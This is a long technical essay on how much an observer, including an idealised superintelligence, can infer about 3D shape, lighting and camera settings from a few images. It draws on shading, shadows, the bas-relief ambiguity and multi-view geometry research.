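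The participant admitted that practice didn't support the prediction, because programs that compress photographs without losing any detail do not simulate objects in space and then correct the simulation's errors. Someone replied that, at current prices, running a cluster of graphics processors to save 500 bits would cost more than the bandwidth saved. This explains why companies don't sell such a compressor, but it leaves open whether one would work.

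The critic later posted a file that served as a small test of the idea. It held a stock photograph of a bismuth crystal, which the critic had altered to look like raw output from an alien sensor, adding random noise to the values. One reader worked out the format and the formula for the noise. Each of the 347,475 pixels contained a random whole number from 0 to 1,676. Recording each number takes about 10.7 bits, so the noise alone needed 465,255 bytes.

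After rearranging the data, the reader compressed the file to 713,248 bytes with a general-purpose compressor and to 712,439 bytes with a purpose-built one. About 65% of the smaller file was noise, and neither method modelled the crystal. The reader thought that a three-dimensional model might compete with dozens or hundreds of photographs of the crystal from different angles, but that with only one, it would not save as many bytes as it took to describe. This fits how description length is calculated, because several views can use a single description of the shape. It also suggests that a single realistic picture may be a much harder case than the apple made of spheres and planes.

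### The cost of connecting a world to a picture

Another objection concerns AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses its actions accordingly. AIXI can use a hypothesis about the world only if it includes a bridge rule, which specifies how the world produces the observer's input. A commenter on titotal's essay argued that bridge rules would account for most of the bits. To get from Newton's law of gravity to a photograph, AIXI must also infer that a camera is taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet with apples. Since AIXI counts every bit equally, the commenter expected it to favour hypotheses with more complicated laws than Newton's and simpler bridge rules.

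The commenter who had defended Yudkowsky's reasoning replied that the bridge rules might fit in a megabyte. The same commenter estimated that the laws take less than a kilobyte, so the bridge rules would be about a thousand times longer. They would also take up about half of the couple of megabytes in the images, even if none of that were noise. The commenter then conceded that a video of an apple falling in a forest might need to be a gigabyte.

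The bridge rule can be very short, though, when the goal is to infer the layout of a scene. A ray tracer's bridge rule is its virtual camera, and a pinhole camera can be described with about seven numbers: three for position, three for direction and one for the distance from pinhole to sensor. At 16 bits each, that is 112 bits. A ray tracer has no gravity or atoms, and its rules for light are crude, but they produce pixels directly, so it is the kind of hypothesis that the commenter expected AIXI to prefer. The objection is therefore strong against deducing physics from an apple but very weak against deducing that the apple is round.

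### Helmholtz and Gibson

Students of human vision had a similar dispute long before. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, held that the light reaching the eye is ambiguous, and that people see a definite world because they unconsciously infer it from past experience. James Gibson, a twentieth-century American psychologist, replied that this account makes the problem look harder than it is. Light in a natural setting has passed through an orderly world, and Gibson argued that the light's structure specifies the surroundings without inference, especially when the observer moves.

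A tiled floor illustrates Gibson's point. If the eye is a height H above the floor and each tile has width W, a tile at distance Z is fW/Z wide in the picture and lies fH/Z below the horizon, where f is again the distance from pinhole to sensor. The ratio of these two lengths is W/H at every distance. With the eye 1.5 metres up and tiles 30 centimetres wide, each tile's width in the picture is a fifth of its distance below the horizon.

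But an artist could paint the same pattern on an upright wall, with tiles that really do get smaller towards the top. The pattern specifies a floor only in a world where tiles tend to be equal and artists seldom paint such walls. Gibson could treat that regularity as a fact about the environment, while a follower of Helmholtz would call it a prior. An observer new to the world could arrive at it by favoring the shortest description, since a level floor with equal tiles takes fewer numbers to describe than a wall with hundreds of unequal ones. Both sides of the 2022 argument were closer to Helmholtz, but they disagreed about whether simplicity could replace experience.

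### Finding space by acting

A moving observer, like Gibson's, can learn about space in another way. The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed over a century ago that people discover space through changes they can cancel by moving. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) gives the example of a red ball that moves a metre away. The image on the observer's retina changes, but the observer can restore it by walking a metre in the same direction. If the ball turns blue instead, no movement by the observer will restore the original image.

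In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned this idea into a procedure based on counting. They showed that the brain of a simulated organism could use it to deduce the dimension of its space without knowing how its inputs and outputs were wired.

An eye can slide along a rail and rotate a coloured filter. It looks at a lamp that can slide along the same rail and change shape. If only the eye changes, its input can vary in two independent ways, and the same is true if only the lamp changes. If both change, the input can vary in only three independent ways, because sliding the eye left has the same effect as sliding the lamp right. The number of shared changes is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which matches the rail's one dimension.

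Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, later gave a more robust version, since the original needed unrealistically accurate measurements. They simulated a rat's head among nine lights. It had 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers, and a random mixing of these 90 signals turned them into 300 input numbers. Another random mixing turned 300 command numbers into 16 controls. Six of these moved and turned the head, and the other ten turned the eyes and opened or closed the pupils and eyelids. The algorithm received only the two sets of 300 numbers, and worked as follows:

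1. It kept the lights still, issued small random commands and recorded how the inputs changed. A standard technique for counting independent directions, singular value decomposition, found 14. There were 14 instead of 16 because, in each eye, the pupil and eyelids both simply control how much light gets in.
2. It held its commands constant while the lights moved. This time it found 27 independent directions, three for each of the nine lights.
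3. It put the two sets of directions together and counted again. Without any overlap there would have been 41, but it found 35, so 41 − 35 = 6 were shared.

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six ways, since it can travel in three directions and turn about three axes. In n dimensions the number is n(n + 1)/2, which gives 1, 3, 6 and 10 for one to four dimensions. When the algorithm issued commands that matched the shared directions, the rat's head moved rigidly, whereas random commands had produced uncoordinated movements of the head, eyes and eyelids.

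The mixing made no difference because equal inputs stay equal under any recoding that loses no information. This is an advantage over methods that recover a grid from correlations, because those methods need neighbouring pixels to have similar values. In *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2019) make the related argument that abstract notions such as space are more than statistical patterns in the input.

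Inferring three dimensions from six shared changes depends on an assumption, because a six-dimensional space with six independent directions of travel and no turning would give the same count. To tell the two cases apart, the algorithm would have to check whether the order of two movements matters, as it does for rotations about different axes. Philipona and colleagues had worked out the mathematics for this check, but their simulation did not yet include it.

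A still photograph doesn't allow even the first count, because nothing in it changes. A fixed webcam watching an apple provides changes of the second kind, but the observer has no commands to compare them with. An observer that already assumes rigid objects in space can recover depth from several frames, and *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* accepts that an agent that knows about space in advance may not need to act. Movement gives an agent without that knowledge a way to find out which changes are spatial.

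Later work did more than count dimensions. The 2016 simulation used a square retina with nine light sensors, which slid about inside a body that sensed roughly where the retina was. The agent scanned its surroundings, jumped to a new place and scanned again. It then paired each retina position before the jump with the position after it that gave the same readings. For example, it might pair position 2 with position 5, and 3 with 6. These pairs describe the jump, and they stay the same if different lights surround the agent. After learning 8,281 such sets of pairs, the agent could recognise the same displacement whether a circle, a square, a triangle or a star had moved.

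In *Discovering space* (2018), Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues built an internal map for a simulated robot arm with an eye-like sensor, using changes that either the arm or its surroundings could produce. The map captured which sensor positions were close together and, with further regularities, how distances compared. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), another simulated arm learnt a map shaped like a plane combined with a circle, where the plane represented its retina's position and the circle represented its orientation.

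Such agents' discoveries depend on the actions they can take. The retina in the 2016 simulation could slide but not rotate, so the agent treated position as spatial and orientation as a property like colour. Another agent in the same work was placed in a world made only of sounds, and it developed the same notion of displacement for changes of pitch.

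## Locating the light source from shading and shadows

The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's way of thinking expected an observer to infer a light source from shadows. An observer that explains its picture with a ray tracer has to place a light in the scene, and moving that light changes the brightness of almost every pixel. How precisely does a picture determine where the light is?

### Shading and two kinds of shadow

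Matte surfaces such as paper, plaster and dry soil roughly follow the Lambertian rule, named after Johann Heinrich Lambert, whose book on the measurement of light appeared in 1760:

I = a L cos θ

Here I is the brightness of the surface, L is the strength of the light, and a is the albedo, the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects. θ is the angle between the direction of the light and the surface's normal, the line perpendicular to it. Brightness is proportional to the cosine of θ because a tilted surface spreads the same beam over a larger area. At 60 degrees the beam covers twice the area, so the surface is half as bright. The camera's position does not affect the brightness, since a Lambertian surface looks equally bright from every side.

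White paper with an albedo of 0.8, tilted 60 degrees away from the light, has a brightness of 0.4L, the same as a grey card with an albedo of 0.4 that faces the light directly. An observer can't distinguish albedo from tilt using one pixel, so they have to compare many points on the same surface.

The direction of the light is easiest to find from a matte ball of one colour, because its brightest point faces the light. If the camera is far away and that point appears halfway from the centre of the disc to its rim, the surface normal there is tilted 30 degrees from the line of sight (the sine of 30 degrees is one half), and so is the light. In practice the brightest point is hard to locate, because brightness follows the cosine of the angle between the normal and the light, which falls only from 1 to 0.985 over the first ten degrees. The edge of the dark side is a much better guide, because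 the cosine falls from 0.17 to 0 over the last ten degrees before the surface turns away from the light.

An attached shadow covers the parts of an object that face away from the light. A cast shadow falls where something else blocks the light, as on the lawn beneath an apple. On smooth surfaces, an observer can tell them apart because brightness fades continuously to the edge of an attached shadow but jumps at the edge of a cast one, as Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille point out in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*.

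### The blurred edge of a shadow

The jump is perfectly sharp only if the light is a single point. The sun is a disc, so between full light and full shadow there is a strip, the penumbra, from which only part of the disc is visible. Rays from opposite sides of the sun cross at the edge of the object and spread apart again behind it at the same angle. That angle is about half a degree, according to *WildRelight* (2026), a set of outdoor photographs for testing software that changes the lighting in a picture. One metre behind the edge, the rays are

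1 m × tan 0.5° = 8.7 mm

apart, so the shadow has a blurred border about 9 millimetres wide on a surface at right angles to the light. Ten metres behind, the border is about 9 centimetres wide.

An observer can run this calculation backwards, dividing the width of the blur by the distance between the edge and its shadow to get the angular size of the source. Because this is a ratio, the observer doesn't need absolute lengths, but it does need both measurements in the same units, which requires knowing some of the scene's geometry. A ceiling panel 60 centimetres wide and two metres above a table edge would blur the edge's shadow by 30 centimetres one metre further down, far more than sunlight would.

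A commenter on titotal's essay went further, and thought a superintelligence could tell from one picture of an apple that the light was very far away, a few degrees wide and therefore very large. The blur at a shadow's edge gives only the light's angular size. Working out its real size also requires its distance, and shadows give only a lower limit for that. Suppose two posts stand 10 metres apart, side by side as seen from the light. A lamp at distance D makes their shadows diverge by about 10/D radians. If the shadows are parallel to within one degree, the lamp is at least 570 metres away, and if it appears half a degree across, it must be at least 5 metres wide. The observer could therefore rule out a lamp on a nearby pole, but could not establish that the light was the size of the sun.

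### Finding the sun in one photograph

If an upright post of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the tangent of the sun's elevation (its angle above the horizon) is h/s. When the two lengths are equal, the sun is at 45 degrees. *Cast and Attached Shadow Detection via Iterative Light and Geometry Reasoning* (2025) extends this idea to objects of any shape. The method draws an arrow in the picture from the centre of an object to the centre of its cast shadow, adds the average difference in depth between the two, and takes the result as the direction of the light. This is approximate for a bush or a bicycle but exact for a thin post, because the line joining the two centres is parallel to the ray from the top of the post to the tip of the shadow.

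*Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (2025) describes a procedure much closer to that of the patient alien, which kept adjusting a scene until it matched the picture. A program fits a flat surface to the ground under a shadow and guesses the sun's elevation and azimuth (compass direction). It then draws the shadow that this sun would cast and changes the guess to reduce the mismatch. People checked the results by eye and rejected cases in which too little of the shadow was visible, and 140 of the test examples had no usable direction in the end.

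Both methods need a clear object, a clear shadow and an estimate of depth. Many photographs don't contain a clear object and its shadow, so *Estimation of natural illumination from a single outdoor image* (Lalonde, Efros and Narasimhan, 2012) combines cues from the sky, the ground, vertical surfaces and convex objects. None of these cues is reliable alone. For example, a thin shadow on the ground shows the line along which the light travels, but if the object casting it is out of view, the sun could be in either direction along that line.

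Bayesian updating can combine such cues. Suppose that, judging from the shadow alone, the sun has a 45% chance of being on the left, 45% on the right, 5% ahead and 5% behind. Suppose that, judging from the brightness of the walls alone, the chances are 60% for the right, 10% for the left and 15% for each of the others. If all four directions were equally likely beforehand and the cues are independent, combining them raises the probability that the sun is on the right to 82%. Lalonde and colleagues also used a prior for the sun's position that they computed from 6 million photographs.

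*Deep Outdoor Illumination Estimation* (Hold-Geoffroy, Sunkavalli and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that estimates the sun's azimuth from a picture. On the paper's own test pictures, the estimate was within 22.5 degrees of the truth 40.2% of the time and within 45 degrees 54.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 25% for random guessing. On 176 harder photographs, the figures fell to 11% and 27%, about the same as guessing.

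Hold-Geoffroy and colleagues trained a neural network instead. Photographs with a known sun position were hard to find, so they used 360-degree panoramas, which show the sky as well as the scene. They located the sun in 38,814 panoramas and cut seven ordinary photographs out of each, giving 271,698 in all. The network assigned each of 160 patches of sky a probability of containing the sun. On the 176 harder photographs, its estimate was within 22.5 degrees of the sun's true azimuth 54% of the time and within 45 degrees 79% of the time.

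The network also tended to place a high sun too low. Hold-Geoffroy and colleagues thought this might be because their training pictures contained few high suns. A prior learned from such pictures would pull estimates toward lower positions. An observer that had seen only one picture would not make this particular mistake, but it would also lack the experience that made the network better than the hand-built cues.

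Recent methods draw on even more training data. They adapt diffusion models, which are networks that learn to generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The adapted models produce an environment map, a picture of the light arriving from every direction. DiffusionLight uses an image generator to add a mirrored ball to the photograph, then works out the surroundings from the ball's reflection. On outdoor pictures with direct sun, *LuxDiT* (2025), which builds on a video generator, cut the error in the direction of the brightest light by nearly half compared with DiffusionLight. *HDR Environment Map Estimation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) describes models that consistently got the sun's position and the amount of cloud right, though this was judged by eye.

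*LUMEN* (November 2026) has the best overall results so far. The test renders grey, matte silver and mirrored balls under the estimated light and compares them with the same balls under the real light. On standard indoor and outdoor collections, LUMEN beat earlier generative methods, including LuxDiT, on nearly every measure. The exception was the angular error for the grey ball, which in tests of this kind usually measures a difference in colour rather than direction. LuxDiT's result is still the more direct evidence for estimating the sun's direction.

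The sun's position can also reveal things about the observer. Lalonde, Narasimhan and Efros (2010), in *What do the Sun and the Sky tell us about the Camera?*, used the sun's position and the look of the sky to estimate webcams' focal lengths, angles and locations. For 22 low-quality webcams across the United States, the estimated focal lengths were off by less than 4% and the angles by about 3 degrees. Combining both cues located webcams with an average error of 110 kilometres. But the method needs a long sequence of pictures and knowledge of how the sun moves, which an observer with three frames of an apple would not have.

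### Pictures hidden in shadows

Even in the shade, light comes from many directions, and an object blocks some of it. Torralba and Freeman showed in *Accidental pinhole and pinspeck cameras* that the blocked light can form a picture of things outside the frame.

A photograph of a hotel room in Spain showed dark patches on a white wall that looked like shadows, but nothing in the room could have cast them. All the light came through a window opposite the wall. Covering the window except for a small hole sharpened the patches into an upside-down picture of the patio outside. The open window had been acting as a very large pinhole, so the pattern on the wall, L, was the sharp picture S blurred by the shape of the window T. This is written L = T ∗ S, where the star means that every point of S becomes a patch with the shape of T. At night, when the view consists of a few street lamps, the wall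 shows a few overlapping copies of the window. Gaps between the leaves of a tree also act as pinholes, and the round spots of light on the ground below are pictures of the sun's disc. A gap five metres up makes a spot at least 4 centimetres wide.

To recover such a picture from a single photograph, Torralba and Freeman had to separate the light on the wall from the wall's own colours. They assumed that paint and furniture caused sharp changes in brightness and that the light caused faint, gradual ones. A program removed the sharp changes and rebuilt the picture from what was left. For one bedroom, this gave a blurred blue area for the sky and a green one for the grass. The results were usually too blurred to recognise, but a deblurring program could often use the same patterns to estimate the shape of a window outside the photograph.

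They got sharper pictures by using objects that blocked the light. Suppose a patch of wall receives 100 units of light, and 98 after someone throws a ball past it. The missing 2 units came from whatever lay behind the ball as seen from that patch. Another patch has a different part of the surroundings behind the ball. So subtracting the picture with the ball from the picture without it gives roughly the image that a pinhole the size of the ball would have made:

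I(pinhole) = I(without ball) − I(with ball)

A shadow is a negative picture of the object's surroundings because it lacks the light the object blocks. When a man walked along a shaded street, his faint shadow was yellow by his feet, where he blocked blue light from the sky, and bluish behind him, where he blocked light from a yellow building. On a cloudy day the shadow was grey. Torralba and Freeman used a three-dimensional model of another street, which relied on people labelling objects in the picture, to turn a walker's shadow into a rough panorama that included a yellow building outside the frame. Indoors, a person standing at a window blocked only a small part of it, and the difference between two frames showed a recognisable building opposite.

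Noise limits how well this method works. Light arrives in separate particles, so two pictures of the same wall always differ slightly, and subtracting one from the other keeps this noise while removing nearly everything else. Torralba and Freeman calculated that the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the fraction of the window that the object covers, so an object covering 1% of the window gives a sharp picture with a hundredth of the original ratio. Three frames would seldom be enough to make up the loss. Averaging n frames improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so the observer would need about 10,000 frames, or five and a half minutes of video at 30 frames per second.

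### Why darker often means farther

Shadows can also help in estimating depth. In *Scaling Laws in Natural Scenes and the Inference of 3D Shape*, Potetz and Lee used a laser scanner that recorded the colour and distance of every point in a scene. In 28 sections of outdoor scans, covering statues and building fronts, rocks, and foliage, they found that darker points tended to be farther away.

Potetz and Lee attribute the link between darkness and depth to shadowed hollows. The inside of a bush or the bottom of a crevice is farther from the camera than the surface around it, and less light gets in. Under an evenly bright overcast sky, for example, the middle of the floor of a long trench as deep as it is wide receives about 45% of the light that open ground receives, ignoring light reflected off the walls. If the trench is twice as deep or half as wide, the figure falls to about 24%. Theorists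 had already predicted that deeper points would be darker under diffuse light, but Potetz and Lee made all their scans on sunny days.

Classical shading gives a different relationship. When the sun is on one side, a bump is bright on the side facing the sun and dark on the other, so brightness follows the slope of the surface. Averaged over the bump, brightness has no correlation with depth. This difference allowed Potetz and Lee to compare the two cues. They removed the fine detail from each depth map, then used the full photograph to restore some of it, quadrupling the resolution. They compared the improvement with the most that a simple linear filter could achieve when trained on the right answers. Their method achieved 44% of that improvement using both relationships, 32% using only the link between darkness and depth, and 12% using only shading.

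By their figures, shadow cues provided 72% of the total gain. The share was 96% for foliage and 76% for rocks, but 35% for statues and buildings, which have fewer deep hollows and gained more from shading. The total gain was small, though. The restored maps averaged only 2.2% less squared error than the blurred ones, partly because the scenes were complicated and the measurements noisy. Shadows can therefore be more useful than shading in scenes full of crevices, but neither cue recovered much depth with such a simple method.

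People seem to use the link between darkness and depth too. Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2023), in *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information*, found that changing luminance contrast within an object altered the depth people saw, but changing it between objects did not. That makes sense if the link comes from hollows being darker, since a black car is no more likely to be far away than a white one.

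The rule that dark means deep can mislead an observer that is wrong about the light source. *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients* gives the example of a rippled surface with a small lamp directly in front of it. The crests and troughs both face the lamp, so both are bright, and the brightness repeats twice for every ripple. An observer applying the rule would see twice as many ripples as there are. The observer would do better to look for cast shadows first, because sharp ones indicate a small source.

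### The bas-relief ambiguity

So far the observer has used shapes to find the light, or assumptions about the light to find shapes. If it knows neither, it can't be sure how deep the shapes are. Sculptors have exploited this ambiguity since antiquity in bas-reliefs, which rise only slightly from their background but look fully rounded from the front.

Suppose a surface has depth f(x, y) at each point of the picture. Belhumeur and colleagues proved that another surface, with depth

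λf(x, y) + μx + νy

produces exactly the same picture if its albedo and lights change to match. The number λ, which must be positive, stretches or flattens the surface, and μ and ν tilt it. The shadows match because these changes turn straight lines into straight lines. A ray that grazes a ridge and lands on the ground behind it becomes another straight ray that grazes the new ridge and lands at the same place in the picture.

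Suppose a ridge 10 centimetres high stands on a flat background, seen from directly above, with a front that rises at 45 degrees and a sheer back. A light 45 degrees above the background casts a 10-centimetre shadow behind the ridge. Halving the ridge's height (λ = 1/2, with no tilt) and lowering the light to 26.6 degrees, whose tangent is one half, leaves the shadow the same length.

| | Full relief | Half-depth relief |
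|---|---|---|
| Height of ridge | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Angle of front slope | 45° | 26.6° |
| Angle of light above background | 45° | 26.6° |
| Length of shadow | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Strength of light | 1 | 1.58 |
| Albedo of background | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Albedo of front slope | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brightness of background | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Brightness of front slope | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lower light has to be stronger to keep the background equally bright, and the gentler slope needs darker paint. With those changes, the Lambertian rule gives every point the same brightness as before. Adding more lights doesn't help, because the observer can transform each one in the same way. Taking more pictures from the same place under different lights doesn't help either.

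The proof assumes a Lambertian surface, distant lights, and parallel lines of sight, which a distant camera nearly has. The part about direct shadows holds for any material. Belhumeur and colleagues also proved that, for smooth convex objects, no other change of shape preserves the shadows in this way.

Some information about a surface's shape falls outside the theorem. According to the 1999 version of *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, highlights on glossy surfaces and light that bounces from one part of a surface to another both depend on the true depth. Large camera movements also reveal the flattening, though small ones may not. Knowing about the surface's albedo helps most. If the observer knows that the albedo is the same throughout, only two candidates remain, the true surface and its inside-out version, in which bumps become hollows. Cast shadows can then show which is correct.

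Real reliefs are usually carved from stone of one colour, so in principle their shading reveals that they are flattened. Belhumeur and colleagues tested this by rendering a human head at between 0.5 and 1.5 times its true depth without changing its albedo, and the differences were too small to notice from the front. Shading can reveal a tenfold flattening. Leonardo da Vinci complained that the shadows in low relief were foreshortened and so looked wrong. He overlooked that moving the light corrects the shadows on a single figure, but his complaint holds for crowded scenes such as Ghiberti's bronze doors in Florence, where one figure's shadow on another doesn't fit the depth the artist meant to suggest.

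### Choosing between paint, shape and light

The vision scientists Edward Adelson and Alex Pentland used a parable to show how an observer might choose among such explanations. A customer asks a workshop to build a stage set that matches a picture when viewed from one seat. The painter offers to paint the picture on a flat board, the metalworker to bend a sheet so that its faces catch the light differently, and the lighting designer to project the picture onto a white board. Any of them could do the whole job alone, and the supervisor chooses whichever combination costs least.

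Suppose the picture has six vertical stripes, alternately light and dark grey. Let a patch of paint cost 10, a fold 3, a plain lamp 5 and a shaped spotlight 30. Painting all six stripes under a plain lamp costs 65. Using three spotlights for the light stripes and a plain lamp for the rest costs 95. Folding the sheet five times under a plain lamp costs 20, making it by far the cheapest option. If one stripe also has a black square on it, the cheapest option is to fold the sheet and paint only the square, for a total of 30.

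The prices act as a prior. If each unit of cost is one bit of description length, the folded sheet is 2^45 times as probable as the painted board. But if a fold costs more than 12, the painted board becomes the cheaper explanation of the same six stripes.

A preference for simpler explanations can also resolve the bas-relief ambiguity. If the true ridge is all one colour, a ridge half as deep would produce the same image only if its paint got darker exactly where the surface slopes, which would be an unlikely coincidence. It would also need an oddly shaped light: to reproduce the same penumbra, a round sun half a degree across would have to become an ellipse about 0.4 degrees high and 0.63 degrees wide. An observer that treats round lights as simpler than elliptical ones could therefore favour the full-depth ridge, if it could measure the penumbra accurately enough. Neither argument helps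 much when the surface is patchy and the sky is cloudy.

One part of the answer doesn't depend on the workshop's prices. If a light's direction is (p, q, r), where p and q run across the picture and r runs in depth, the bas-relief change turns it into

(p/λ, q/λ, r + (μp + νq)/λ)

The ratio of p to q is the same in all of these scenes, so the light comes from the same side of the picture in each. For example, an observer that sees an apple with cast shadows can conclude that the light is at the upper left. But the observer can't tell how far the light is in front of or behind the apple, or how deep the apple is, without assuming something about the paint, the lamp or the shape, or seeing the apple from another angle.

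## Recovering shape and viewpoint from successive frames

An observer with a fixed camera can still see an apple from another angle if the apple turns. titotal accepted that two frames of a slightly turning apple could suggest a solid object, and sketched how. The observer would find patches of red that seem to match across the two frames. Patches near the apple's centre would have moved further than those near its edge. Some would have vanished at one side and new ones appeared at the other, while nothing similar would have happened outside the red area. The sketch is sound, but two frames leave more undetermined than it implies.

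### A turning apple

Take the apple to be a ball with a radius of 100 pixels in the picture, and put the camera so far away that its lines of sight are practically parallel. Vision researchers call such a picture an orthographic view. Let x be a mark's distance to the right of the apple's centre and z its distance towards the camera, both in pixels. If the apple turns through an angle θ about its stem, the mark moves to

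x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

and stays at the same height in the picture. After a 10-degree turn, a mark in the middle (x = 0, z = 100) has moved 17 pixels, but a mark at x = 87 and z = 50 has moved only 7. The strip that turns out of sight is just 1.5 pixels wide, so the observer would struggle to see titotal's disappearing marks. After a 30-degree turn, the strip would be 13 pixels wide.

The observer needs two numbers per mark to describe these movements as changes in a flat pattern, one for sideways movement and one for up or down. Describing them as a solid object turning about its stem takes only one number per mark, its depth, plus a few bits for the turn. With 100 marks and 8 bits per number, this saves 800 bits minus those used for the turn. If the marks only slide sideways, the flat description is equally short for two frames, but a third frame adds another 100 numbers. With the solid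 object, a third frame adds only the few numbers that describe the next turn, because the marks stay in the same places on its surface.

The observer can also test whether the object is rigid, meaning that the distances between its parts stay fixed. For an apple turning about its stem, the observer checks whether each mark stays at its original height. *Structure from two orthographic views of rigid motion* (Bennett, Hoffman and colleagues, 1989) gives an algorithm that tests rigidity for four or more points and any rigid movement.

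The observer can't determine how deep the apple is from two orthographic views, though. It knows neither the angle nor the depths, and a larger angle can be offset by smaller depths. If it wrongly assumes a turn of 20 degrees instead of 10, it can still reproduce the second frame exactly by replacing every depth z with 0.51z + 0.13x. That describes an apple about half as deep as the real one and slanted to one side. The same marks would even disappear at its edge. The change has the same form as the bas-relief ambiguity, except that the observer adjusts the motion instead of the light. *Motion and structure from orthographic projections* (Huang and Lee, 1988) showed that two orthographic views of a rigid body allow infinitely many combinations of shape and motion.

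A third frame removes this freedom. If the real apple turns another 10 degrees, the flattened one has to turn 42 degrees in total to put the central mark in the right place. A mark that began 50 pixels to one side is then about 6 pixels out of place.

In 1979 the vision scientist Shimon Ullman proved the general result that three orthographic views of four points determine how the points are arranged and how the views are oriented, up to a reflection in the picture plane (as stated in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*, Longuet-Higgins, 1991). The points must be rigidly connected and not all in one plane, and the views must differ. Because of the reflection, the same views fit both a ball turning one way and a hollow turning the other. If one part passes in front of another, the observer can usually tell which is right.

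Ullman's theorem assumes rigidity, which the data can contradict. Three views of four points supply 24 measurements, two for each point in each view, but a rigid arrangement and the changes of view take only 21 numbers to describe. The measurements must therefore satisfy three extra equations, and those from four dots moving at random would almost never do so.

Yudkowsky's observer also gets three frames, but they show a falling apple that may not be rotating. Even if it isn't, the camera's angle on it changes as it falls. An apple one metre away that drops 20 centimetres from the level of the lens ends up 11 degrees below the lens, so the camera sees a little more of its top.

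### Two views from a nearby camera

In an orthographic view, an object looks the same size at any distance. A camera close to the scene records nearer objects as larger, and two frames are then enough to recover shape and viewpoint if the observer knows the camera's focal length (the distance f from pinhole to sensor) and the centre of its image. Researchers call a camera calibrated when both are known.

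Matching n points between two frames gives 4n measurements. There are 3n + 5 unknowns: three coordinates for each point, three numbers for the camera's rotation and three for its change of position, minus one because the frames don't determine the overall scale. Since 4n must be at least 3n + 5, n must be at least five. Five points can leave several separate solutions, and extra points usually narrow them down to one.

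The epipolar constraint is the key to solving for these unknowns. The scene point that produced a mark in the first frame must lie somewhere along one line of sight. That line of sight appears as a line in the second frame, called an epipolar line, and the matching mark must be somewhere on it.

In symbols, let p = (x, y, 1) be the mark's position in the first frame, measured from the image centre in units of the focal length, and let p′ be its position in the second. If R is the rotation between the two views and t is the change of position, then

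p′ · (t × Rp) = 0

The cross product t × Rp is perpendicular to both t and Rp, so the equation means that the two lines of sight and the line joining the two viewpoints lie in one plane. If the camera slides to the right without turning, the equation reduces to y′ = y, so every mark stays on its own row. How far it moves along the row gives its depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a slide of 10 centimetres, a mark one metre away moves 100 pixels and a mark two metres away moves 50.

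Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, published a way to recover the scene from this constraint. The eight-point method of Longuet-Higgins (1981), in *A computer algorithm for reconstructing a scene from two projections*, works as follows:

1. Match at least eight points between the two frames.
2. Combine t and R into a table of nine numbers, E, so that the constraint becomes p′ᵀEp = 0. Each match then gives one linear equation in the nine numbers. Eight equations are enough, because multiplying all of E by a constant changes nothing.
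3. Split E into a rotation and a direction of movement. The algebra allows four combinations.
4. For each combination, extend the two lines of sight to each mark until they meet, and keep the combination that puts the marks in front of both cameras. Measurement errors can spoil this test for a few marks, so Duke University's course notes recommend choosing the combination with the majority in front.

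The method needs eight points instead of five because its second step treats the numbers in E as independent, when only five of them are. With the extra points, the observer only has to solve linear equations. The method is sensitive to small errors in the matches, but shifting and rescaling the pixel coordinates first removes much of the problem. It also fails if all the points lie on one flat surface.

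The method assumes the matches between frames are already known, and finding them may be the hardest step for an observer looking at titotal's field of grass. The blades look much alike, and one wrong match can throw off the whole reconstruction.

### Recovering the camera's own settings

An observer that starts with little knowledge wouldn't have a calibrated camera. It can still write the epipolar constraint in raw pixel positions by replacing E with a different table of nine numbers, F. Seven of the numbers in F can vary independently, and the change of viewpoint accounts for five, so each pair of frames gives two equations about the camera's calibration.

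In 1992, *Camera Self-Calibration*, by Faugeras, Luong and Maybank, used these equations to calibrate a camera without a test pattern. The camera had five unknown settings: the focal length in pixel widths and in pixel heights, the two coordinates of the image centre, and the angle between the rows and columns of pixels. Each camera movement gives two equations. The four equations from two movements leave a curve of possible settings, so the method used three different movements, which give six. The program solved five of the equations, which can have 32 solutions, and used the sixth to pick the right one.

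*Self Calibration of a moving camera from point correspondences and fundamental matrices* (Luong and Faugeras, 1997) showed that three frames, which contain three pairs, are enough if the camera's settings stay the same. Two frames are enough if the focal length is the only unknown setting. *Estimation of Relative Camera Positions for Uncalibrated Cameras* (Hartley) recovered a separate focal length for each of two frames, along with the cameras' relative placement, and showed that matched points can't supply anything more. This agrees with the count, since five numbers for the placement and two focal lengths make seven.

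These results assume perfect measurements, and small errors can make an estimate from three frames useless. In simulations, Faugeras and colleagues matched 20 points for each movement and added random errors to their positions. The true focal length was 640 pixel widths. One set of three movements gave an estimate of 520 with errors of 0.1 pixels and 175 with errors of 0.2 pixels. A set that differed in only one movement gave 688 and 553 for the same errors. More movements improved the results, but they thought the necessary precision was at the limit of what software could then achieve.

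How much the observer can learn about the camera's settings also depends on how the camera moves. If it slides without turning, every mark moves along a straight line through one fixed point, whatever the focal length, so the observer learns nothing about the settings. *Self-Calibration from Multiple Views with a Rotating Camera* explains that views from a camera turning on the spot have no epipolar structure, because they all come from one point in space, but can still be used to calibrate the camera.

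For example, suppose a camera turns until a mark at the centre of the picture has moved 176 pixels. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the camera has turned 10 degrees, and a mark that began 364 pixels further out moves 213 pixels. If the focal length is 2,000 pixels, the camera has turned 5 degrees, and the outer mark moves 185 pixels. The observer can work out the focal length by comparing how far the two marks move. The rotation gives no information about depth, because near and far marks in the same direction move together.

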